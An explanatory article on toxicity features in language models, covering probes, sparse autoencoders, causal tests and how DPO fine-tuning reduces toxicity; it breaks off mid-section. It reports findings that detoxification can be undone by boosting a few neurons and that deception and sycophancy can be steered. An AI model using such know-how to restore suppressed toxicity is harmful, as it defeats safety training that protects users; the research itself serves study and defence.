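# Acting on toxicity features in language models: fine-tuning, suppression during generation, and human review

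## What a toxicity feature is and how it is found

A toxicity feature is a direction in a language model's activations that tracks toxic (rude, hateful, threatening or demeaning) language. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer for each piece of text. When they lie far along this direction, the text is usually toxic or about to become so. Researchers have found such directions in small open models, including GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

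In an experiment, "toxic" means whatever the chosen labels or scoring program mark as toxic. Under one common definition, from the automated toxicity scorer Perspective API, a comment is toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that others would probably quit the conversation (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, *RealToxicityPrompts*, 2020).

### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, picks one, appends it and starts again. The model has a few dozen layers between its input and output.

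For each token, the model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,024 in GPT-2 Medium and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). The vector starts as the token's embedding, a fixed list that the model looks up. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it, so the vector at any point is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, in a step called unembedding, the model compares the vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The best matches become the most likely next tokens.

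Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens: a head takes something from the residual stream of one token and adds it to the stream of another. In this way an insult early in a sentence can affect a prediction many tokens later. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Every neuron has a fixed value vector, and the neuron's activation sets how much of that vector goes into the residual stream. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, write the output of an MLP layer as

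MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ

where x is the residual stream vector coming in, vᵢ is the value vector of neuron i, mᵢ is its activation, and the sum runs over all neurons in the layer. In GPT-2 the activation is mᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x). Here kᵢ is a second fixed vector, the neuron's key vector, and σ is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones to nearly zero. Llama, Gemma and Mistral multiply this activation by a second product of the same kind, but the output is still a weighted sum of value vectors.

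### Concepts as directions

The dot product kᵢ·x is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. It measures how far x extends along the other vector. For example, if a residual stream had only two numbers, x = (3, 1), and a toxicity feature had the direction v = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, then v·x = 2.4 + 0.6 = 3, so the feature would have strength 3 in x. A vector at right angles to v would give 0, and one pointing the opposite way would give a negative number.

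A real residual stream has room for many such directions, and one vector can have components along many of them at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a layer that represents an input as showing the Matterhorn by having a large component along each of the directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak".

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than today's models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that, in the word vectors of an earlier kind of language model, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one offset stood for gender. The idea is now called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are.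 Counterexamples refute the strong form. Language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, for instance. The weak form is hard to disprove, but success with one concept in one model implies little about other concepts or models. Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify the model, the place inside it, the definition of the concept and the dataset for each claim. They include detoxification as an example of linear structure, with evidence from GPT2-XL, GPT-J, OPT and LLaMA3 8B. In the studies they review, the effects for sentiment and detoxification peak in the middle layers and weaken towards the last ones, so the choice of layer matters as well as the choice of direction.

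### Finding the direction with a linear probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. Yang and colleagues built one for each of four models. They used the Jigsaw dataset, a collection of online comments with human toxicity labels that began as a public competition on comments from Wikipedia. Their version holds 561,808 comments. They ran each comment through the model, took the residual stream at the final layer, averaged it over all the tokens to get a single vector x̄, and then fitted a vector v and a number b so that

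P(toxic) = sigmoid(v·x̄ + b)

agreed with the labels as well as possible. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The language model itself does not change during this training. The fitted v is the toxicity feature, and since the dot product with an average equals the average of the dot products, the same v also gives a reading for each single token.

To see what the probe had learned to detect, Yang and colleagues applied the unembedding step to v as if it were a residual stream vector. Most of the highest-scoring tokens were swear words.

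| Model | Layers | Numbers per residual vector | MLP neurons per layer | Probe accuracy | Swear words and sexual insults among the top tokens listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 95.6% | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 92.6% | 2 of 6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 2,304 | 9,216 | 96.1% | 4 of 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 91.0% | 6 of 6 |

Unlike the others, Llama's list mixes two spellings of one swear word and the word "dirty" with fragments such as "kommen" and "iyah" that have no obvious link to toxicity.

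The accuracy figures may make the probe look better than it is. *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection* (2018) reports that 89.83% of the 159,571 comments in the original Jigsaw training set are harmless, so a program that always answered "harmless" would be right about 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues do not give the balance of their larger set. If it is similar, 91% accuracy is barely better than that program's, while 96% is a real improvement. AUROC does not depend on the balance. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer it to accuracy for this kind of work, partly because it needs no threshold.

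A probe can also be used to search for toxicity features inside a model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained an earlier probe of the same design on GPT-2 Medium, with 94% accuracy, and then looked for MLP value vectors that point in nearly the same direction as the probe. Unembedding those vectors gave recognisable groups of words. One vector promotes vulgar words along with "garbage" and "trash", another promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and a third promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". Unlike the probe, which the researchers trained separately, these vectors are part of the model's own weights.

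### Difference of means

The second method needs no training at all. Collect activations on toxic text and on non-toxic text, average each group, and subtract:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the toxic average and μ⁻ the non-toxic one. The reading is again v·x. The method works best on matched pairs of texts, because whatever the two texts in a pair share cancels out in the subtraction. With unmatched texts, v also includes any other difference between the groups, such as topic or length.

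Yang and colleagues also tried a variant that requires no labelled comments. They averaged the embeddings of five vulgar words, averaged those of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome", and used the difference between the two averages as their toxicity direction.

A probe and a difference of means can give different directions from the same data, because the probe is trained to find the best boundary between the groups, while the difference of means only joins their centres. Bajwa and Poesio compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, the probe was better at detecting the behaviour and the difference of means was better at steering it. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, the reverse was true. They did not study toxicity, so their results are a reason to try both methods on it but don't show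 which would work better.

In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) used the difference of means to reduce toxicity in Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, and pointed out a weakness of using a single vector. Toxic comments include insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity groups. If these occupy different regions of activation space, one average direction will move all of them the same way. Makarov did not check whether they occupy different regions.

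### Sparse autoencoders

A probe and a difference of means both start from a concept that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts from the activations alone. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, give its two steps as

h(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

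x̂ = W_dec h(x) + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, multiplies x by a matrix W_enc, adds a fixed offset b_enc, and applies a function σ that sets negative or small values to zero. The result h(x) is a list of numbers, nearly all zero, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. The second line, the decoder, uses those numbers to rebuild an approximation x̂ of the original vector. The dictionary has many more features than the vector has numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, the residual stream has 2,304 numbers per token, and Goyal and colleagues used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

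For feature f, the direction v is column f of the decoder matrix W_dec. The feature's strength in x is entry f of h(x), which the SAE computes by taking the dot product of x with row f of the encoder matrix, adding the offset and applying σ. An SAE therefore uses one vector to measure a feature and another to add or subtract it, while a probe uses the same vector for both.

Training an SAE requires no toxicity labels, but the features have no names, so someone has to find the toxic ones. Goyal and colleagues fed in a string of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms and noted the five features that responded most strongly and the ten that responded to the most tokens. They then read automatically generated descriptions of each feature on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, and discarded the irrelevant features. This left three to eight features in each layer they examined (layers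 5 and 10 of GPT-2 Small and layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B).

### Which kind of toxicity

In all of these methods, what counts as toxic depends on the examples used to find the feature. The top tokens of the four probes, the word list for the SAEs and the five vulgar words behind the embedding variant lean towards profanity. A feature found this way may respond weakly to a politely worded threat or to a demeaning stereotype with no slur in it.

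There is some direct evidence that toxicity involves more than one direction. Yang and colleagues took the 128 value vectors in GPT-2 Medium that best matched their probe and extracted the three main directions among them. The first corresponded to strong curse words, the second to milder insults such as "stupid" and "idiots", and the third to sexual terms. Of the model's value vectors, 74.7% pointed towards toxicity on at least one of these directions and away from it on another. They used the single probe for the rest of their analysis because they could not cleanly sort neurons into toxic and anti-toxic ones with three directions. This practical choice leaves open how much a single direction misses.

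### From a direction to a response

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction v while the model generates text, so that x becomes x − αv, where α is the steering strength. Ablation removes the direction's component from x. If v has length 1, this replaces x with x − (v·x)v; with an SAE, ablation sets the feature's entry in h(x) to zero. In the two-number example above, steering with α = 1 lowers the reading from 3 to 2, and ablation lowers it to 0. Neither result guarantees less toxic text, because a direction can correlate with toxicity without causing it.

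The standard test uses 1,199 especially hard prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues took from English web text. The model continues each prompt, usually for 20 tokens, and an open-source classifier called Detoxify scores the continuation from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). Without intervention, the four models Yang and colleagues tested averaged between 0.49 and 0.55. Scores from different classifiers can't be compared directly. GPT-2 Medium averaged 0.545 on these prompts under Detoxify, but 0.453 when Lee and colleagues scored it with Perspective API. Detoxify also shares a data source with the probes, because its original version was trained on the Jigsaw Wikipedia comments, according to Hanu's model card for the classifier, *toxic bert*.

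Once developers have located a toxicity feature, they can fine-tune the model, suppress the feature during generation, or use its activation to flag text and features for people to review. Fine-tuning and suppression are meant to prevent toxic output, so the natural measures of success are how toxic the output still is and how much fluency or ability the model has lost. Flagging leaves the output unchanged until a person or a rule acts on the flag. Because its purpose is detection, it is measured by the share of toxic items it catches and the share of harmless items it flags by mistake. It can also detect toxicity in text that the model reads but did not write, such as a user's message.

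## Testing whether a feature causes toxic output or only accompanies it

A feature direction causes toxic output if changing only the activations along it changes how toxic the text is. Some directions predict a behaviour almost perfectly and still fail this test. They can be used to flag toxic text, because flagging only requires the feature to be strong when the text is toxic, but they can't be used to suppress it, because suppression works only if the direction influences which words the model generates.

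To run the test, researchers add the direction to the activations at several strengths, let the model continue the same prompts and score the results. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) reports such a test on Pythia-1B, a small open model. The direction was a difference of means over 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts. As the multiple added to the activations went from −5 to 5, toxicity on 1,000 prompts rose steadily from 0.47 to 0.69, so the direction had a causal effect. After the model had gone through detoxification training, positive multiples of the direction found in the new weights had no effect, and negative ones raised toxicity to 1.0. A causal result therefore holds for one set of weights, and developers who fine-tune a model have to repeat the test.

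### Why a good predictor may have no effect

A feature can accompany toxic output without causing it because the two share a common cause. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021) gives the example of a program that labels animal photographs. Dogs often appear on grass, so grass predicts the label "dog", but adding grass to a picture without a dog does not make it a picture of a dog. A toxicity direction might likewise track heated topics or the style of web comments.

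A model can also represent something accurately and make little use of it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma-2-2B-it about real places and invented ones such as "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented places. Adding the difference-of-means direction, which also separated them perfectly, made the model refuse less often. A second direction, built from words that tend to open cautious or confident answers, detected the invented places about as well and cut made-up answers to about 40%. The two directions were nearly at right angles. Many directions can detect the same thing, and detection scores do not show which will change the output.

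The same model normally wraps JSON, a data format, in code-block markers. One direction both separated wrapped from unwrapped output and, when added, removed the markers every time. None of 100 random directions of the same length did so. This control matters for toxicity too, because adding any large enough vector can garble the text and lower its toxicity score.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes SAE input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely. Few features do both strongly. In Gemma-2-2B and 9B, input features were most common in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous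 word had been "primary".

Arad and colleagues measure a feature's output score by amplifying it on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checking how much more likely its associated words become. This takes one run of the model per feature. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) had found SAEs uncompetitive at both steering and detection, while difference of means was among the best detectors. Features with low output scores partly explain the poor steering. SAE steering scored 0.191 on the benchmark at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-it, and 0.546 after Arad and colleagues discarded those features, though prompting the model still scored 1.075. The benchmark covers general concepts rather than toxicity, but the same problem applies to toxicity features that researchers find by feeding in swear words, because this search favours features that respond to profanity, whether or not they produce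 it.

### Comparing detection and steering in one model

Together, several earlier studies suggest that logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, finds the best direction for detection, and that difference of means finds the best one for steering. Those studies used different models and measures, whereas Bajwa and Poesio tested this rule within one pipeline on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

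They combined the two methods with three ways of pooling the tokens of a text: using only the last token, averaging all of them, or learning a weight for each (attention pooling). Attention pooling works only with a trained probe, so this gave five detectors. They used all but the two last-token detectors as steering vectors, scaling each so that a strength of 1 moved the average activation without the behaviour to the average with it.

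To measure steering, they had the model read a transcript without the behaviour and answer whether the behaviour was present. With D as the probability of "yes" minus that of "no", the effect is

effect = (D_steered − D_without) / (D_with − D_without)

where "with" and "without" refer to transcripts that do and don't show the behaviour. An effect of 0 means that steering changed nothing, and 1 means that the model judged the steered transcript as it would one with the behaviour. The results below are for data unlike the training data, with steering at strength 2.

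| Behaviour | Best detector (AUROC) | Best steering vector (effect) |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, averaged tokens (0.722) | Difference of means (0.35, role-play set) |
| High-stakes awareness | Logistic regression, averaged tokens (0.774) | Difference of means (1.34) |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token (0.879) | Logistic regression, attention pooling (0.77) |

Sycophancy was an exception, which Bajwa and Poesio attribute partly to their data. The sycophantic and candid replies shared a template and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging over all tokens weakened the difference. Bajwa and Poesio also never steered with the last-token direction, which detected sycophancy best.

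Steering changed the model's answers about transcripts much more than its own writing, which is a larger problem for anyone hoping to suppress a behaviour. A separate model rated the replies generated in unfamiliar high-stakes conversations from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and the best vector raised the average only from 1.67 to 2.38. The clearest exception was sycophancy, where difference of means at strength 1 raised the rating from about 1 to 9.42, but coherence fell to 4.17. All the steered examples started without the behaviour, so the experiments tested only whether steering could induce it.

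Several precautions from this study also apply to toxicity. Researchers should test detection and steering separately, score the text the model writes, and start from prompts that produce toxic output. They should also choose a layer for each purpose, since for high-stakes awareness detection worked best at layer 20 and steering at layers 6 to 10. Pooling may matter too, because averaging over a long comment can easily dilute the signal from a single insult.

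Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered two models away from toxicity using difference-of-means and probe directions, and neither method was better in both models. In Gemma-2-2B, difference of means raised the success rate from 62.5% to 70.8%, while the probe direction raised it only to 63.5%. In Llama-2-7B, the probe direction raised it from 62.8% to 71.4%, compared with 67.9% for difference of means.

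### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is a measure from the study of causation that Wang and Jordan adapted to learned features. Let Z be 1 when a feature is on and 0 when it is off, and let Y be 1 when the output is toxic. Write Y(Z = 1) for the outcome if someone forces the feature on. Then

PNS = P(Y(Z = 1) = 1 and Y(Z = 0) = 0)

This is the share of cases in which the output is toxic with the feature on and harmless with it off.

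Suppose that researchers run a model on 100 prompts, and 60 outputs are toxic with the feature forced on and 35 with it forced off. At least 25 prompts must have responded to the feature in the expected way, so the PNS is at least 0.25. This is the general lower bound:

PNS ≥ P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 0))

where "do" means that someone sets the value instead of merely observing it. The PNS is exactly 0.25 if the feature never makes an output less toxic: 25 prompts respond to it, 35 give toxic text either way and 40 never do. But the same totals would also appear if 60 prompts became toxic with the feature on, 35 became toxic with it off and 5 never did, which gives a PNS of 0.60.

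Researchers could run a language model twice on the same prompt with the same random choices, once with a component intact and once with it altered, and count the prompts whose output changes. This isn't possible in medicine, where nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Testing many components this way takes a lot of compute. LLaMA-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, and each would need its own runs on every prompt.

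### Choosing attention heads with CausalDetox

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, avoid those runs by estimating a lower bound on the PNS from recorded activations. They need to account for confounders, which are factors that affect both a head's activity and toxicity. An invented example with 200 texts shows why:

| Type of text | Toxic when the head is active | Toxic when it is inactive |
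|---|---|---|
| Heated arguments | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Film reviews | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| All texts | 73 of 100 (73%) | 17 of 100 (17%) |

The difference is 56 percentage points over all texts but zero within each type of text, so the head looks like a strong cause only when the types are pooled. If the type of text is the only confounder, the correct lower bound is the average of the differences within each type, which is 0 here. *Causality in the Can* (2024) applies the same formula to diet cola and body weight.

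Wang and colleagues have no list of the relevant confounders. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and rebuilds it, on the outputs of all the heads. For each text i, its 32 compressed numbers, cᵢ, stand in for shared factors such as topic and style. They then fit a linear model that predicts the toxicity label from a head's output zᵢ, with weights β, and from cᵢ, with weights γ. Up to a constant, the head's score is

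(1/2σ²) Σᵢ [(β·(zᵢ − z̄))² + 2(β·(zᵢ − z̄))(γ·(cᵢ − c̄))]

where z̄ and c̄ are averages over all texts and σ² is the variance of the prediction error. The first term is large when the head's output helps to predict toxicity even with the shared factors in the model. The second depends on how the head's contribution varies together with theirs.

Wang and colleagues steered the heads with the highest scores: 36 in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-7B, 18 in Vicuna-7B and 5 in Mistral-7B. For comparison, they applied the same kind of steering to heads chosen by how accurately a probe on each head detected toxicity. They used ToxiGen (machine-generated statements about social groups), Implicit Hate (hate speech written by people) and ParaDetox (toxic sentences with polite rewrites). Each cell gives three average Detoxify scores: without steering, with heads chosen by probe accuracy, and with heads chosen by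 PNS.

| Model | ToxiGen | Implicit Hate | ParaDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.250 / 0.208 / 0.183 | 0.299 / 0.236 / 0.214 | 0.475 / 0.379 / 0.364 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.178 / 0.164 / 0.139 | 0.228 / 0.195 / 0.155 | 0.387 / 0.358 / 0.348 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.159 / 0.133 / 0.121 | 0.236 / 0.217 / 0.194 | 0.310 / 0.283 / 0.248 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.256 / 0.173 / 0.152 | 0.283 / 0.167 / 0.145 | 0.456 / 0.435 / 0.381 |

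PNS selection gave the lowest toxicity in all twelve comparisons, but some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. For example, the two methods differ by 0.01 for Vicuna-7B on ParaDetox, and each varies by more than 0.02. PNS also preserved fluency better in the main ToxiGen example, where LLaMA-3-8B's perplexity stayed at 13.0 with PNS-chosen heads but rose to 19.4 with accuracy-chosen heads. On the larger Vicuna-13B, steering had almost no effect, with scores between 0.204 and 0.215 compared with 0.213 without it.

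The PNS score is based on labels for sentences the model read, not ones it wrote, so a high score is a reason to suspect that a head causes toxic output, but confirming it requires changing the head. Wang and colleagues silenced heads in LLaMA-3-8B without any steering. On ToxiGen, silencing the 36 heads with the highest PNS scores lowered toxicity from 0.250 to 0.209. Silencing the 36 with the highest probe accuracy lowered it only to 0.239 and more than doubled perplexity. In a separate test with steering tailored to each input, steering 36 random heads lowered toxicity only to 0.245, while steering heads chosen by PNS lowered it to 0.173.

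These tests support using PNS to choose heads. However, about five sixths of the measured toxicity remained after the researchers silenced the chosen heads, so the results do not support the paper's stronger claim that these heads are a minimal set that is necessary and sufficient for toxicity.

### The assumption about hidden confounders

The method assumes that the 32 compressed numbers capture every important factor that affects both the heads and toxicity. If they miss one, the score may reflect correlation rather than cause. In the invented example, leaving out the type of text would give the head an estimated effect of 0.56 when its true effect was zero. The head's activity must also vary enough among texts that are similar in these factors. If a head were active in every heated argument and in no film review, its effect would be indistinguishable from that of the topic.

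Statisticians have disputed this use of compressed data to replace unseen confounders. *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020) gives two simple cases where it fails. In *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020), Wang and Blei replied that the cases break the method's assumptions and restated those assumptions. The critics agreed that the restated assumptions are sufficient. An earlier defence of the method, *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019), advises against using it when the causes affect one another. Attention heads do affect one another, since heads in later layers read what earlier heads added to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues accept that the selected heads may differ from the true causes if the autoencoder misses a confounder, and they do not claim to have identified the model's full causal structure.

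### Feature splitting

A causal test can also miss a real cause by changing only part of it. Larger SAEs often divide one broad feature into several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, a feature for words starting with L may split into one for uppercase L and one for lowercase l. If a toxicity feature splits this way, suppressing one of the narrow features leaves the others active.

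Goyal and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with the best single feature from an SAE with about 65,000 features, and again with the best from one with about 16,000. Averaged across steering strengths and the two layers tested, toxicity was 0.062 higher with the larger SAE. They then steered with the sum of the decoder vectors of all the toxic features they had found in the larger SAE. This reduced the gap to 0.01, and the text remained fluent.

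Selecting features by statistics such as the difference in average activation can miss relevant ones. Liu and colleagues found that features with similar directions can have similar steering effects even when some of them rank low on these statistics. Their method starts with high-ranking features and adds lower-ranked ones with similar directions. For one selection method on Llama-2-7B, this raised the detoxification success rate from 80.8% to 85.3%, but it made no difference on Gemma-2-2B (73.8% both times). When a single SAE feature has little effect on toxicity, researchers should therefore test it together with features that have similar directions before concluding that it only accompanies toxic output.

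## How ordinary fine-tuning reduces toxicity inside the model

Developers can make a model less toxic without locating any of its features. They fine-tune it on examples of better and worse text, which adjusts its weights to make the better text more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular way to do this. Researchers have since examined how DPO changes models' toxicity features.

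### The DPO loss

DPO needs a collection of prompts, each with a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. For detoxification, the preferred text is harmless and the rejected text is toxic. Training changes the model's weights so as to lower a loss, which for a prompt x is

L = −log σ(β[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)])

r(x, y) = log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained continues x with y. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the original. So r is positive if training has made y more likely, negative if it has made y less likely, and zero if it has not changed the probability. σ is the sigmoid function, and β is a fixed positive number.

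Before training, r is zero for both continuations and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training raises r to 2 for the harmless continuation, making it about seven times as likely as before, and lowers r to −8 for the toxic one. The difference is 10, so with β = 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues used, the loss falls to −log σ(1), or 0.31.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes β as the balance between fitting the preferences and staying close to the reference model. A difference of 10 here gives the same loss as a difference of 1 would with β = 1, so a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model. The paper that introduced the method, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), calls β times r an implicit reward because it replaces the separate reward model that earlier methods had to train. Pairs that the implicit reward still ranks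 in the wrong order influence each update the most.

The loss has no term for activations, neurons or directions, but the main experiments used a toxicity feature to help produce the training data. Lee and colleagues prompted GPT-2 Medium with sentences from Wikipedia and had it continue each one twice. It generated the harmless text normally, and the toxic text while a technique called PPLM pushed its activations towards their toxicity probe. This gave 24,576 pairs, of which training used about 6,000 before it stopped improving. Yang and colleagues used the same pairs for all four of their models.

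*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) instead builds its pairs from toxic sentences and rewritten versions of them. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) uses probes in DPO itself, a step towards training that targets chosen features.

### The first explanation: avoiding the toxic neurons

In January 2024, Lee and colleagues compared GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO. Its average toxicity score from Perspective API fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. F1, which measures the overlap between the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and the real continuations, barely changed (0.193 before and 0.195 after).

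Fine-tuning had hardly changed the weights. Lee and colleagues compared each parameter with its original by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Every similarity was above 0.99, including those for the value vectors that promote swear words and insults, so the model still contained everything it had used to write toxic text.

The toxic neurons were less active after DPO. Training had slightly shifted the residual stream entering their layers, giving it a smaller component along the neurons' key vectors. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset that lets the model bypass the toxic neurons.

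The offset came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the direction opposite to the offset, but they still contributed to it because most neurons in GPT-2 have a small negative activation at any given moment. If a neuron's activation is −0.05 and its value vector changes by −d, the neuron's output changes by +0.05d. Thousands of these contributions add up to a noticeable shift.

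If this account is right, it should be possible to bring the toxicity back without retraining the model. Lee and colleagues altered seven of the most toxic neurons to activate more easily, and toxicity returned to 0.458, about where it had started, while perplexity and F1 stayed at the DPO model's levels. The model had therefore kept its ability to write toxic text, but this doesn't establish that DPO had reduced toxicity by quietening those neurons, because strengthening a few neurons could produce toxic text whatever DPO had done.

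### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang and colleagues tested that second point with activation patching. They ran the original model with the activations of chosen neurons set to their average values after DPO. If DPO works by reducing the activations of toxic neurons, patching only those neurons should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does.

Researchers patched the 256 neurons whose value vectors best matched the toxicity probe. In GPT-2 Medium, DPO lowered the Detoxify toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.210, a drop of 0.335. Patching the 256 neurons lowered it only to 0.465, a drop of 0.080. These neurons therefore account for 24% of DPO's effect on toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, and for less in the other models.

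| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | With 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

An appendix to Yang and colleagues' paper gives Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221 instead of 0.191, which would raise its share to about 18%.

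The toxic neurons' measured share of the effect also depends on the method. It was 31.8% in one earlier workshop version of the work, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, which switched off the most toxic neurons. It was 4.9% in another, *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* (2024), which measured how much less the neurons contributed along the probe direction. Patching is also imperfect because it holds each chosen neuron at one average level for every prompt, whereas the level in the real DPO model varies with the text. By all three methods, the toxic neurons account for less than a third of the effect, so most of it must come from somewhere else.

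### Small shifts in four groups of neurons

To find the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each MLP neuron adds to the toxicity feature. If w is the probe direction scaled to length 1, neuron i adds mᵢ(vᵢ·w), where mᵢ is its activation and vᵢ its value vector. DPO barely alters vᵢ, so almost all of the change in this contribution comes from mᵢ. The contribution falls when a neuron that points towards toxicity becomes less active, or when one that points away from it becomes more active.

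Between 52% and 58% of the neurons in each model contributed less to toxicity after DPO, and the others contributed more. These opposing changes largely cancel, leaving a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by the direction of their value vectors and the sign of their activations before DPO. The last four columns give each group's share of these neurons.

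| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change during DPO | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Falls further below zero | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises towards zero | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |

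Two of these groups are less intuitive because their neurons have negative activations. Suppose a neuron points away from toxicity, with v·w = −0.5, and has an activation of −0.10. The product is positive, so the neuron adds 0.05 to the toxicity feature. If DPO raises the activation to −0.06, the neuron adds only 0.03. The two negative groups are so large in GPT-2 Medium because 87% of all its MLP neurons have negative activations on average, compared with about half in the other three models.

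A positive activation of a value vector that points away from toxicity can make swear words less likely without necessarily promoting kind words. Yang and colleagues showed this by reversing some of these vectors and unembedding them, which produced swear words.

Patching the groups one after another showed each group's effect. In GPT-2 Medium, patching the positively active toxic neurons lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.407. Adding the negatively active neurons that point away from toxicity lowered it to 0.216, close to DPO's level, and patching all four groups lowered it to 0.139, below DPO's level. Patching all four also lowered toxicity more than DPO did in Mistral-7B (to 0.138), but slightly less in Llama-3.1-8B (0.278) and Gemma-2-2B (0.260). F1 fell in every model, for example from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2 Medium.

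Some of this success is built into the method, because the four groups contain only neurons that had already moved the right way along the probe. But the results also suggest that the probe direction affects the text the model writes, since patching all the neurons that had moved the wrong way raised toxicity in every model, to 0.853 in GPT-2 Medium. The four groups leave those neurons out, which explains how patching the groups can reduce toxicity more than DPO itself does.

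Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much a neuron's activation shifted and how closely it aligned with the probe. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, measured the size of the changes regardless of sign and found a U-shaped pattern. The neurons most aligned with toxicity and those most opposed to it changed most, and those in between changed least. The two findings are compatible because a simple correlation can miss such a pattern, and together they show that DPO spreads its changes unevenly across the whole network.

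### Reproducing the effect without training

If many small shifts are enough, it should be possible to make them directly. Yang and colleagues did this with a method they call activation editing, which changes the model's activations as it runs but not its weights. It needs a toxicity direction, but no preference pairs or DPO model to copy.

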